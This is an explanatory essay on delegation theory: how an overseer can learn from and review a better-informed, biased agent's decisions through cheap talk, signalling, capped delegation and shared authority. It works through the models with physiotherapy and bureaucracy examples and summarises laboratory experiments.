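# Does seeing an agent's decision let an overseer check it? Private information and review after the fact

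## Delegation, private information and review after the fact

Delegation theory, a branch of economics and political science, studies what happens when one party leaves a decision to another who knows more about it and wants something slightly different. Legislatures leave rules to agencies, boards leave strategy to chief executives, and patients leave treatment to doctors. The party who delegates can usually see the decision and often keeps some power to change it. How useful that power is depends largely on what she can learn from the decision itself.

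Suppose a doctor prescribes eight sessions of physiotherapy for a patient's bad knee. She can't assess the knee herself, but she knows that the clinic earns money on every session, and she suspects that the doctor prescribes somewhat more than she would choose if she had his training. Her suspicion is plausible. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) cites research on obstetricians who steered patients into too many caesarean sections and on estate agents who got homeowners to sell too quickly and too cheaply. What can she learn about her knee from the number of sessions the doctor prescribed?

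A patient who understands her doctor's aims can sometimes work out what he knows from what he prescribes, and then choose what suits her. If he always adds two sessions to the number she needs and prescribes eight, she can infer that she needs six and book those. She gets the benefit of his training, and his slant does her no harm. If this always worked, anyone with the power to review a decision would have little to fear from a slanted expert.

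The argument holds only if three things are true. First, the prescription has to vary with the state of the knee. A doctor who prescribes eight sessions to everyone with a limp may be right about many of them, but his patients learn nothing about their own knees from the number.

The patient also has to be able to work out the facts from the prescription. To do that, she must know the doctor's slant. If he might be adding either two or four, a prescription of eight could mean that the true number is six or four. She must also be able to learn everything that matters to her from that single number. Aybas and Callander doubt that this is possible in medicine, where even a precise diagnosis does not reveal to a patient which treatment she would like best. Many older models assume that one number is enough. Callander (2008), in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, calls this simple kind of expertise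 invertible, meaning that one recommendation is enough to turn a layperson into an expert.

Finally, the doctor has to keep prescribing as he did before anyone started adjusting his prescriptions. This is probably the easiest condition to overlook. A doctor who wants eight sessions and knows that the patient will take off two has a reason to write ten. If she realizes this and takes off four, he has a reason to write twelve.

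### Counting the losses

The overseer is the party who delegates a decision and later reviews it. The agent is the better-informed party who makes or proposes the decision. Economists also call the overseer the "principal" or "receiver", and the agent the "sender" or "expert". The state is the set of facts that determine which decision is best, and only the agent knows it. Bias is the distance between the outcomes the agent and the overseer want, given the same facts.

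Quadratic loss is the usual measure for comparing arrangements. It is the square of the distance between what a person got and what that person wanted. Aybas and Callander measure outcomes from the overseer's ideal, which puts her ideal at 0 and the agent's at *b*, the bias. An outcome *x* gives her a payoff of −*x*² and him a payoff of −(*x* − *b*)². A miss of one session is a loss of 1 and a miss of four is a loss of 16, so both will accept a small certain error to avoid a gamble on a large one.

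Suppose the right number of sessions for the patient is a whole number from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely as far as she knows, and the doctor always wants two more than the right number. If she leaves the choice to him and does nothing afterwards, every outcome is two sessions off, and her loss, the square of the error, is 2² = 4. If she ignores him and decides alone, her best choice is five. That is right on average but can be off by as much as five in either direction, so her expected loss is 2 × (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25) / 11 = 10. If she knew what he knows, she could choose the right number and lose nothing.

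Agency loss is how far the overseer falls short of that last benchmark, in which she knows what the agent knows and decides for herself. Under full delegation in this example, it is 4. The patient does much better relying on the doctor than guessing, despite his bias, and relying on him would still be better if his bias were three (a loss of 9). With a bias of four (a loss of 16), she would do better to guess.

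Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe the delegator's problem as a trade-off between a loss of control and a loss of information. In the knee example, the loss of control is 4 and the loss of information is 10. Review after the fact is attractive because it seems to avoid both losses by letting the agent use his knowledge and the overseer then remove the agent's bias.

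### Who moves when, and who can promise

Under full delegation the agent decides and the overseer leaves the decision alone. This requires commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a rule that one may later wish to break. Once the doctor has written eight, a patient who knows his bias would like to cut it to six, and if he expects her to do that, he will not write eight. A milder version, in which the overseer fixes a list of permitted decisions and lets the agent choose freely from it, also requires commitment, because she has to keep to the list even when the agent has a good reason to go outside it.

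Advice reverses the allocation of authority. The agent sends a message and the overseer decides, having promised nothing.

With a right of override, the overseer sees the agent's decision and may replace it with any other. If the decision has no effect until she has finished with it, the agent has authority on paper, but her position is hard to distinguish from that of someone taking advice, such as a patient who can freely rewrite a prescription before the first session. Override differs from taking advice when the decision has already had effects by the time she acts, because some of the sessions have taken place or the money has been spent. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Giving Advice Versus Making Decisions*, study a mixed case, in which an overseer hands over part of her authority and keeps the rest for use after she has seen what the agent did.

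A veto is a cruder tool. The overseer can accept or reject the agent's proposal but cannot amend it, and if she rejects it, a fixed alternative takes effect, usually the status quo. If a doctor proposes eight sessions, a patient with a veto can choose only eight or none. If the right number is six, she loses 4 by accepting and 36 by refusing, so she accepts, and the doctor can propose eight knowing that she will.

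An extra power to intervene can leave an overseer worse off, because it affects what the agent does even when she doesn't use it. In Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), the overseer prefers handing over control to asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

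### What a decision can reveal

Economists distinguish two ways an informed party can convey what he knows. Cheap talk is communication that has no direct consequences for the sender, binds no one and cannot be verified. Signalling here means conveying information through an action that has consequences of its own for the person who takes it. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the field, contrasts a friend's telephone message, which takes almost no effort to leave and could contain anything, with the diploma on a doctor's wall, which she would face large penalties for misrepresenting.

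The standard example of signalling comes from the economist Michael Spence. Workers know how able they are and employers do not, but employers can see how much education each worker has. Able workers find education easier, so there can be a level of schooling that they will complete for a higher wage and less able workers will not. Employers can then infer ability from schooling. If applicants could only claim to be able, they would all do so, and employers would learn nothing. Sobel concludes more generally that cheap talk can inform only where senders with different information want the receiver to do different things. Job applicants all want the higher wage, whatever their ability. The doctor is more likely to be believed, because he wants more sessions for a bad knee than for a good one.

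How much a decision reveals about the facts depends on how the agent's decisions vary with them. In a separating equilibrium, different facts lead to different decisions, so the overseer can infer the facts completely. She learns nothing in a pooling equilibrium, where the agent makes the same decision whatever the facts. Much behaviour falls between the two, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a laboratory game that shows how awkward these intermediate cases can be.

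In this game, a worker knows which of four situations has arisen, and a manager does not. They can pursue project A, B or C. Both prefer A in the first situation, B in the second and C in the third. In the fourth they disagree, because A would earn the manager 120 and the worker 10, C would earn the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B would earn them 80 each. A worker who is free to choose picks C in the third situation, where it is best for both, and also in the fourth, where it is best only for him.

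Managers in the experiment could not revise a project after delegating it, but the payoffs show what would happen if they could. If the conflict arises four times in ten and each of the other situations twice in ten, a manager who sees C should think conflict twice as likely as agreement. Switching to A would earn her 80 on average, compared with 40 for keeping C. But if she and the agent agreed, the switch would replace a project worth 100 to each of them with one worth nothing to either.

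That calculation also assumes the worker's habits stay fixed. If he expects the manager to change C to A, he does better to pick B in the conflict situation, as long as she leaves B alone, which she would on these numbers. But then C signals agreement again, so she has no reason to change it, and he is tempted to go back to picking C.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is the standard tool for resolving such circular reasoning. It describes what both parties do and believe when neither wants to change what they are doing. The agent does the best he can given how the overseer will respond. The overseer does the best she can given her beliefs about the state, which follow from the agent's actual behaviour by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence. In such an equilibrium, the patient may take two off the prescription only if the doctor adds two when he expects her to take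 it off.

Bayes' rule does not determine what an overseer should believe after seeing a decision that never occurs in equilibrium, yet the equilibrium can depend on that belief. Sobel describes a labour market in which all workers get the same schooling because employers would take any other amount as a sign that the worker is the least able. As long as the least able worker prefers getting the same schooling as everyone else to being identified, nobody chooses another amount, so employers never see evidence against their belief. The same market typically has a continuum of such equilibria and a continuum of separating equilibria, and theorists have put much work into restrictions on beliefs that would rule some of them out. Cheap talk has a similar problem. Even when the agent and the overseer want exactly the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the agent babbles and the overseer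 ignores him.

People seem to communicate somewhat better than the theory predicts. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment, when the manager kept the decision and the worker could only send a message, workers almost always told the truth where interests agreed and distorted it where they conflicted. Their messages carried more information than equilibria without randomisation predict, and allowing for randomisation accounts for part of the gap. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suspect that even calculating workers benefit from keeping messages informative because a modest share of managers take them at face value. That explanation fits the overall pattern, but their separate measures of credulity and aversion to lying did not strongly predict how individuals behaved.

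### Weber's expert and the question of abdication

This worry is much older than the models. In his essay "Bureaucracy", the sociologist Max Weber held that the power of a fully developed bureaucracy is always "overtowering", and that the political master faces the trained official as a dilettante faces an expert. He thought this was true whether the master was a parliament, an elected president or a monarch. He said officials protect their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. The economist Kenneth Arrow made a milder observation about medicine in 1963, in a passage that Aybas and Callander quote. He wrote that because the physician knows so much more than the patient, she must delegate much of her freedom of choice to him.

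In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994), Lupia and McCubbins take Weber to mean that a legislature which delegates to experts has in effect abdicated. They contrast him with scholars who point to the powers a legislature still has over its agencies, from screening appointments to setting budgets. In *Learning from Oversight* (1994), they object that each camp assumes what it ought to show. Weber's followers assume that legislators cannot overcome their ignorance, while the other scholars assume that legislators do overcome it because they have the means.

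Their own answer is that, as long as the legislature can still reward and punish, delegation amounts to abdication if and only if the agent knows so much more than legislators about the consequences of his actions that they cannot tell beneficial actions from harmful ones. In that case, the power to punish is useless, and how the legislature fares depends entirely on whether the agent happens to share its goals.

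This standard is lower than the one the tempting argument sets. In the example of the patient with a veto, suppose the doctor always adds two sessions to the right number. If he proposes three, the right number is one, and she refuses because she would lose 4 by accepting and only 1 by refusing. If he proposes eight, she accepts. She can tell a proposal that helps her from one that does not, so by the standard of Lupia and McCubbins she has not abdicated. Yet she still bears the full agency loss of 4 each time she accepts.

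For legislators who cannot tell the difference, Lupia and McCubbins look mostly to information from outside the decision, such as direct monitoring, the agent's own reports and testimony from informed third parties. Monitoring takes time and effort, and the people who report may have reasons to mislead. Any overseer in a position to review the decision can see it without extra effort, and it is the one thing that Weber's secretive official cannot hide from her.

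## When one unknown number separates agent and overseer

How much a decision reveals depends on how much private information the agent has. In the model that most later work starts from, the agent's only private information is a number, *t*, between 0 and 1. The overseer considers every value equally likely. She wants the final decision, *a*, to equal *t*, so her loss is (*a* − *t*)². The agent wants it higher by a fixed amount *b*, which both of them know, so his loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)². For the patient with the bad knee, 0 could stand for no physiotherapy and 1 for the longest course on offer, with the doctor always wanting slightly more than suits her. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, call this the "uniform quadratic" case.

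### Subtracting the bias

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the agent picks the decision he likes best, ignoring how the overseer will respond. When *t* is 0.5, he picks 0.6, and she subtracts 0.1 to get 0.5, just as the patient took two sessions off the prescription. The same subtraction works for every other value of *t*, so her expected loss is 0.

This is the simplest case of invertible expertise. The overseer must know the agent's aims, and actions must be related to outcomes in a simple way. Aybas and Callander make this second requirement clear by separating an action from the outcome it produces. In the standard model, a straight line of known slope connects actions to outcomes, and the overseer lacks only the line's height, so one point fixes the whole line. If she learns which action produces the agent's favourite outcome, she knows what every other action would produce, and therefore which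 action is best for her. Callander doubts that real expertise is often like this. But the assumption gives the overseer the best possible chance of learning from what she sees, which makes it useful for finding other things that could go wrong.

If the overseer can freely override the agent's decision before anything has taken effect, the decision is cheap talk, and the number he picks matters only through what she infers from it. Once he expects her to take off 0.1, he adds 0.2, just as the doctor had a reason to write ten sessions to get eight. This argument doesn't cover decisions that have effects before she acts.

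The overseer can't learn *t* exactly by working out how the agent distorts his decisions. Suppose some pattern of decisions did reveal *t* exactly, however oddly he had scrambled it. She would then implement 0.5 when *t* was 0.5 and 0.6 when *t* was 0.6. But when *t* is 0.5 the agent wants 0.6, and he can get it by making the decision he would make if *t* were 0.6. He would do so, and the pattern would stop revealing *t*. The argument works for any bias above zero, provided that *t* can take every value in its range.

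An agent can have reason to report the number honestly if the possible values are far enough apart. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) uses a version in which the number is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. An agent who wants 5.5 when the number is 5 would rather the overseer choose 5 than believe the number is 7 and choose that. Honesty is an equilibrium for any bias up to 1, half the distance between neighbouring values. By the same reasoning, a doctor who wanted half a session more than the right whole number would have no reason to lie, but one who wanted two more would.

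### What the agent can credibly convey

Full revelation is impossible in the continuous case, but the agent may still convey useful information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in an article also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in every equilibrium of their model the agent divides the range of *t* into intervals and conveys only which interval contains the true value.

In the uniform quadratic case, if the overseer learns only that *t* lies between two points, every value between them is equally likely. She therefore chooses the midpoint, which minimises her expected squared error.

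Of any two decisions he could get the overseer to make, the agent prefers the one closer to *t* + *b*. He is indifferent only when *t* + *b* lies halfway between them. Below that value of *t* he prefers the lower decision, and above it the higher one, so all the values of *t* that lead to the same decision form an unbroken interval.

Now take two neighbouring intervals that meet at a cut *c*, the lower one of length *L* and the upper one of length *M*. The overseer's decisions are their midpoints, *c* − *L*/2 and *c* + *M*/2. Halfway between those two decisions lies *c* + (*M* − *L*)/4. The agent has to be indifferent when *t* equals *c*, so

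*c* + *b* = *c* + (*M* − *L*)/4, which gives *M* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest has length *L* and there are *N* of them, they fill the range from 0 to 1 when

*NL* + 4*b*(1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)) = *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *L* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

With *b* at 0.1, the left-hand side of that condition is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the agent can use at most two. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The agent reports whether *t* is below or above 0.3, and the overseer chooses 0.15 if it is below and 0.65 if it is above.

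The agent reports honestly because the two decisions are far apart. When *t* is 0.25, he wants a decision of 0.35 and would exaggerate slightly if he could. But the only exaggeration available leads to 0.65, which is 0.30 too high, while the truth leads to 0.15, which is 0.20 too low. The two reports also differ in how much they tell the overseer. Because the agent always wants more, he can be fairly specific when he reports that little is needed, but a report that much is needed covers everything from 0.3 to 1.

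An observer might never see the overseer override anything in this equilibrium. The agent can pick 0.15 when *t* is low and 0.65 when it is high, and she will let both decisions stand because they are what she would choose on the same information. If he tried 0.4, she could replace it with 0.15, the same outcome as if he had picked 0.15, so he would gain nothing. Blume and colleagues point out that cheap-talk models always allow this, since the response to an unexpected message can be the same as the response to an expected one. Even if she never uses it, her right to override is the reason he makes only two different decisions, whatever he knows.

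Other equilibria exist too. There is always the babbling one, with a single interval. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that the equilibrium with the most intervals is the best one for both parties, judged before the agent learns *t*. They also show that if the parties coordinate on it, the overseer does better the closer their preferences are. (Their existence proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired. The theorem was right.)

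A more serious reason to doubt the exact cut at 0.3 is that the agent and overseer share a language, so he can say something the equilibrium doesn't allow for. If he announces that *t* is above 0.633 and the overseer believes him, she will choose the midpoint of what remains, about 0.817. He prefers this to the 0.65 he would otherwise get exactly when *t* is above 0.633, so she has good reason to believe him, and the old equilibrium no longer holds. The economist Joseph Farrell proposed ruling out any equilibrium that this kind of credible announcement would upset, and Aybas and Callander note that his test rules out every equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model. The prediction of exactly two intervals is therefore less secure than it looks from the algebra, but full revelation is still impossible.

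### What the right to override costs

We can calculate each arrangement's expected loss from the average squared distance to the midpoint of an interval of length *L*, which is *L*²/12. An overseer with no agent to consult picks 0.5 and has an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.0833.

With free override, the overseer faces an interval of length 0.3 three times in ten, and her average loss is 0.3²/12 = 0.0075. The other seven times, the interval has length 0.7 and her average loss is 0.7²/12 = 0.0408. Her overall average loss is therefore 0.3 × 0.0075 + 0.7 × 0.0408 = 0.0308. This is far lower than her loss with no agent, but far higher than the 0 that subtraction seemed to give.

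If she instead hands over the decision and cannot take it back, the agent picks *t* + 0.1 every time. The choice is always off by 0.1, so her loss is 0.1² = 0.01, a third of what it is when she can override.

Under free override, her loss comes entirely from imprecise information, because the decisions are right on average within each interval. Under full delegation, it comes entirely from giving up control. The agent doesn't gain from her right to override either. He loses nothing under full delegation but 0.0408 when she can override, because he bears the imprecision as well as the distance between their aims. As Aybas and Callander observe, the expert in this model would be better off if he could transfer his knowledge to her for free. She would then choose *t*, and he would lose only 0.01. He can't, because she has no reason to take his word.

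She can do better than full delegation by capping what the agent may choose. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this kind of restricted delegation in the late 1970s and early 1980s. When *b* is 0.1, the best cap is 0.9. If *t* is at most 0.8, the agent picks *t* + 0.1 as before, and her loss is 0.01. If *t* is higher, he would like to exceed the cap, so he picks 0.9. The error then ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, and its average square is 0.2²/12 = 0.0033. Her expected loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033 = 0.0087. For any bias *b* up to one half, the best cap is 1 − *b* and the expected loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

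The cap is set at 1 − *b* because that is the decision the overseer would make herself if she knew only that the cap was binding. It binds when *t* lies between 1 − 2*b* and 1, and the midpoint of that range is 1 − *b*. She therefore has no wish to change the agent's decision when he picks the highest one allowed, but she does when he picks a lower one. If he picks 0.6, for example, she knows that *t* is 0.5, and everything she gains from the arrangement depends on her commitment not to act on that knowledge.

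In the standard setting, a cap on the agent's discretion does as well as any general mechanism the overseer could commit to, including a scheme of reports and promised responses. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016) cite proofs of this in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, an earlier version of their experimental study.

### Why giving up control can pay

The example is typical. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, give the overseer's expected loss with *N* intervals as

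1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

With two intervals, the second term alone equals *b*², the entire loss from full delegation, and the first term makes the total larger. With more intervals, the second term is larger too. So in the uniform quadratic case, the overseer would do better to let the agent decide whenever the agent's message would convey any information.

That is the core result of *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, and its limits are easy to find in this case. Two intervals are possible only if *b* is below 0.25. Above that, the agent's message is worthless, so an overseer who keeps the right to override does no better than she would with no agent, and her loss is 0.0833. Full delegation still gives a smaller loss until *b*² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.289. This is also the standard deviation of *t*, a common measure of how spread out its possible values are.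 The overseer should therefore hand over control as long as the agent's bias is smaller than the standard deviation of what she doesn't know.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Loss with free override | Loss with full delegation | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
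| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

The top of the table shows that the right to override does little harm in absolute terms when the agent and overseer nearly agree. Perhaps surprisingly, though, the loss from free override grows relative to the loss from delegation as the bias shrinks. Cutting the bias from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the loss from delegation by a hundred, but the loss from free override by only about nine. Even a tiny bias forces the agent to be vague, because each interval has to be longer than the last and the differences add up.

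At a bias of 0.3, the overseer does worse by delegating fully than by deciding alone, but does much better than either by delegating with a cap of 0.7. A cap remains worthwhile until the bias reaches 0.5, where it leaves the agent no choice.

An overseer who can't enforce a cap can instead give control to an intermediary, and *Authority and Communication in Organizations* identifies cases in which this is her best choice. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.25, so that he can tell her nothing credible, and the intermediary's bias is 0.125. The agent's and intermediary's aims then differ by only 0.125, which is close enough for the agent to tell the intermediary credibly whether the number is above or below 0.25. The overseer's expected loss is 0.0521, against 0.0625 if the agent decides and 0.0833 if she does. She accepts a small bias in the person who decides because the agent will tell that person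 more than he would tell her.

### Where the result stops holding

All of this assumes that the overseer can commit. She gets the gain from 0.0308 to 0.01 only if she will leave a decision of 0.6 alone when she knows that 0.5 would suit her better.

The comparison also depends on the overseer knowing the agent's bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof review work in which the bias depends on something only the agent observes. Communication may then become more informative, and either delegating or keeping control can be better. The same is true in some models where the agent sees only part of what matters, or where the overseer has private information of her own. If agents dislike lying, their messages also reveal more, and an overseer who keeps control may do better than one who delegates.

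The result can also fail in their own game, which has three projects and one situation of conflict, because the manager can be indifferent between two projects and so willing to randomise. In the uniform quadratic case, the overseer always has a single best response to what she has heard, so she never has a reason to randomise. Suppose that when the worker asks for C, the manager picks C with probability 7/11 and A with probability 4/11. In the conflict situation, asking for C then earns the worker (7 × 120 + 4 × 10)/11 = 80 on average, which is what he gets for certain by asking for B. He is therefore willing to ask for B some of the time, and this keeps a request for C informative enough for the manager to respond as she does. At intermediate levels of conflict, this equilibrium earns her more than any form of delegation, because a worker who holds the decision himself knows which project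 he prefers and never randomises. The equilibrium is demanding, though, because both players have to randomise in just the right proportions.

### Authority and communication in the laboratory

Cai and Wang's experiment comes closest to the model with a single number, and people in it did try the subtraction. In the three main sessions, 92 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in randomly formed pairs. The agent saw the number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message, and the overseer then chose a decision from 1 to 9. The overseer's payoff was highest if her decision matched the number, and the agent's was highest if her decision exceeded it by a set bias (0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4). At a bias of 4, theory predicts that messages convey no information about the number.

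Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as predicted, but they always carried some information. At a bias of 4, the correlation between the number and the message was 0.39 rather than the predicted 0. When agents said 5, for instance, the average true number was 3.25. Cai and Wang could classify about three quarters of their subjects by how they reasoned. Some agents told the truth, while others named the decision they wanted. Some overseers took messages at face value, and others, whom Cai and Wang call inverters, subtracted the bias. Subtracting the bias recovers the true number if the agent named the decision he wanted, but gives too low a number if he told the truth. When the number was 7, a noticeable share of overseers chose 3 because the agent had truthfully said 7 and they subtracted 4.

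The overseers didn't benefit from the extra information. At the largest bias, they earned 65.8 points a round on average, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Agents earned 36.9, more than the theoretical prediction of 29.5. The messages contained useful information, but overseers couldn't reliably extract it without knowing which kind of agent they faced. Practice didn't seem to help either, as Cai and Wang found no clear trend towards the predicted behaviour in a session of 31 rounds.

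Overseers in that experiment could not give up control, but *Authority and communication in the laboratory* (Lai and Lim, 2012) let overseers choose between delegating fully and keeping the decision while hearing a message from the agent. It used two games. In one, the agent's favourite action was the overseer's least favourite, but they agreed about all the others. An agent who knew that the overseer would never choose his favourite had no reason to mislead her about the rest. Overseers almost always kept control, and agents told the truth. In the other game, the agent always had an incentive to claim that their interests agreed, so his message should have carried no information and delegation was the better choice. Overseers delegated significantly more often than they kept control, but a non-negligible share kept it, and some agents did pass on information. Lai and Lim explain this with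 a model in which people reason only a limited number of steps ahead. On this account, overseers kept control because they expected agents to be less than fully strategic, and the agents' behaviour was consistent with that expectation.

The experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof adds the option of restricting the agent. It had 466 subjects in Amsterdam, in two waves, the first in 2014. Workers and managers played 20 rounds in which the manager kept control and heard a message, and 20 in which she delegated but could forbid some of the three projects. Managers then chose between the two arrangements. The conflict situation arose in 25, 40 or 60 per cent of rounds, depending on the session.

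Managers used restrictions much as the theory recommends. When they had to delegate, they allowed 2.6 projects on average at the lowest level of conflict, 1.9 at the middle level and 1.7 at the highest. But when they could choose whether to delegate, they kept control in 63, 65 and 71 per cent of cases respectively. They delegated even less when they could choose only between full delegation and control, keeping control in 85 per cent of cases at the middle level of conflict and 94 per cent at the highest.

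Workers' messages were more informative than the theory predicts, and the gap was largest where conflict was most common. There, the theory predicts a score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely messages track the situation. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof found 0.67, although workers admitted to a conflict in only 12 per cent of the rounds that had one.

Keeping control earned managers significantly more than delegating at the middle level of conflict, but the difference was not significant at the other two levels. At the highest level, both arrangements did worse than ignoring the worker and always choosing A. The overseers in Cai and Wang's experiment had the same problem at the largest bias. In both experiments, agents revealed more than the theory predicts, and the overseers who most needed to discount what agents told them did it poorly.

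Later studies mostly attribute the excess honesty to strategy rather than a preference for telling the truth. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, found that the vast majority of truthful messages in their strategic games were best responses to the senders' beliefs about the other players. The form of communication also seems to matter. In an experiment by Brandts and Cooper (2025), where several agents with private information had to coordinate, managerial control worked best when everyone could chat freely, because agents then rarely lied. The standard model predicts no benefit from adding free-text chat, because it treats any sufficiently large set of messages as equivalent to any other.

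People may also keep control because they like having it. Dessein and Holden (2021) cite experiments in which subjects gave up expected earnings to keep control of decisions. This preference probably explains some of the reluctance to delegate, though Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof found little sign of it in their data. Managers' answers to questions about power and control did not predict who delegated, but managers who had earlier earned more under delegation than under communication were more likely to delegate when given the choice.

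## When the agent's decision takes effect before the overseer acts

In the standard model, the agent can pick any number because his decision has no effect until the overseer acts. Suppose instead that a course of physiotherapy lasts ten weeks. The doctor sets the intensity for the first week, and the patient sees his choice before setting it for the other nine. If he exaggerates to get her to choose a higher intensity later, the first week goes ahead at an intensity that even he thinks is too high. Because misleading her leads to a first week he dislikes, his decision is a signal and no longer cheap talk.

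In Gailmard and Patty's model of this kind of divided authority, the overseer chooses how large a share to hand over and commits to that size, but she doesn't commit to how she will use the share she keeps.

### Two signals and a share of authority

The state *t* is again a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, but now neither the agent nor the overseer observes it. Each sees one private signal, which is high with probability *t* and low otherwise. If *t* is 0.8, each has an 80 per cent chance of seeing a high signal, independently of the other.

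Someone who has seen *m* signals, of which *k* were high, should estimate *t* at (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 2). With one signal, the estimate is 1/3 or 2/3. With two, it is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4.

The overseer wants both decisions to equal *t*, and the agent wants both to equal *t* + *b*. Each one's loss is a weighted average of the squared errors in the two decisions, with weight *w* on the agent's decision and 1 − *w* on the overseer's. In the physiotherapy example, *w* is one tenth.

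An overseer who decides everything using only her own signal has an expected loss of 1/18, or 0.0556. If she knew both signals, her expected loss would be 1/24, or 0.0417. Learning the agent's signal would therefore reduce her expected loss by 1/72, or about 0.0139, and she should not accept an added loss greater than that to get it.

### When the agent stays honest

An honest agent makes the decision he thinks best, which is 1/3 + *b* after a low signal and 2/3 + *b* after a high one. The overseer subtracts *b*, works out which signal he saw, and combines it with her own. The same subtraction failed in the standard model. Whether it works here depends on what the agent does after a low signal. He has a reason to mislead her only in that case, because he wants her decision to be higher.

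If she believes that his signal was high, her decision rises by 1/4, whatever her own signal was. Honesty leaves her decision *b* below the one he wants. Pretending puts it 1/4 − *b* above. On her part of the outcome, he therefore gains

*b*² − (1/4 − *b*)² = *b*/2 − 1/16.

To pretend, though, he has to choose 2/3 + *b* when he would like 1/3 + *b*. That adds (1/3)² = 1/9 to the loss on his own part. Weighting the two parts by their shares of authority, he stays honest as long as

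(1 − *w*)(*b*/2 − 1/16) ≤ *w*/9, which gives *b* ≤ 1/8 + (2/9) × *w*/(1 − *w*).

Gailmard and Patty derive this condition in the online appendix to *Giving Advice vs. Making Decisions*. When *w* is zero, the agent only gives advice, and he is honest up to a bias of 1/8. Giving him any authority raises that limit. The 1/8 is half the distance between the two decisions he can induce, as in Cai and Wang's version with separated numbers.

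The overseer's own knowledge makes the agent harder to trust. If she had no signal, his signal would move her decision by 1/3 instead of 1/4, and his advice would be honest up to a bias of 1/6. Because she has evidence of her own, she responds less to his, so a lie overshoots the decision he wants by less and he has more reason to tell one. *Delegation and Consultation with Contingent Information* also studies a principal and an agent who both have private information, and finds that the agent's expectations about what the principal knows affect both how informative his communication is and who ends up with the authority.

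Giving the agent authority also removes the babbling equilibrium. If the overseer ignored his decision, he would have no reason to distort it. He would choose the lower number after a low signal and the higher one after a high signal, so the overseer would be wrong to ignore his decision.

### What honesty costs the overseer

Take a bias of 0.15, slightly too large for honest advice. The condition requires *w*/(1 − *w*) to be at least 0.1125, so the agent needs 10.1 per cent of the authority. (The doctor's one week in ten falls just short, since it keeps him honest only up to a bias of 0.1497.)

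The agent decides his part knowing only his own signal and aims 0.15 too high, so the overseer's loss on that part is 1/18 + 0.15² = 0.0781. She decides the rest knowing both signals, with a loss of 0.0417. Her weighted average loss is 0.0453, compared with 0.0556 if she decides everything on her own signal, so she keeps almost three quarters of the value of his information. If she handed him the whole decision, her loss would be 0.0781, which is worse than deciding everything on her own signal.

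Under full delegation in the standard model, the overseer gained only if she left the agent's decision alone even when she knew how to improve it. Here she also knows that his part was too high, but the first week is over, so she can't change it. She still has to keep her promise about the size of his share, because if the agent expected her to take back the first week, he would be giving cheap talk again.

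The share the agent needs grows with his bias, because a more biased agent gains more from misleading the overseer. This reverses the ally principle, the usual expectation in political science that overseers delegate more to agents who share their goals. In this model, the overseer gives authority to a less trustworthy agent because she could not otherwise believe him, and gives none to a close ally because he tells the truth without it.

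The overseer loses 1/72 + *b*² for each unit of authority she gives the agent. She loses the 1/72 because he decides his part without her signal, and the *b*² because he aims too high. A larger bias therefore raises both the amount of authority he needs and the loss per unit. Delegation stops benefiting her when the total loss, *w*(1/72 + *b*²), reaches the 1/72 she gains from his signal. This happens at a bias of about 0.201, when he needs roughly a quarter of the authority. If his bias is slightly larger, she does better to keep all the authority and rely on her own signal, so his share drops from about a quarter to zero.

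The overseer could also give the agent too little authority to keep him honest and accept that he will sometimes present a low signal as a high one. Gailmard and Patty show that she does worse in such equilibria than when she gives him enough.

### Letting the agent see what the overseer knows

So far the agent has decided without knowing the overseer's signal. Gailmard and Patty call this the opaque case. In what they call top-down transparency, the agent sees the signal before deciding. For example, the patient might tell the doctor how her knee has been at home before he sets the first week's intensity.

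Openness of this kind seems helpful, since he can now use both signals. But it also makes lying cheaper. When his own signal is all he has, a low one and a high one call for decisions 1/3 apart. Once he knows hers as well, his signal moves the best decision by only 1/4. An agent who pretends is therefore only 1/4 away from the decision he wants, and pays 1/16 instead of 1/9. What he gains on her part is the same as before, so he needs more authority to stay honest. The condition becomes

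*w* ≥ 1 − 1/(8*b*).

At a bias of 0.15, this is 16.7 per cent instead of 10.1. But the overseer also gains, because the agent's part of the decision now reflects both signals and she loses only *b*² per unit of authority. With these numbers, the two effects almost cancel out.

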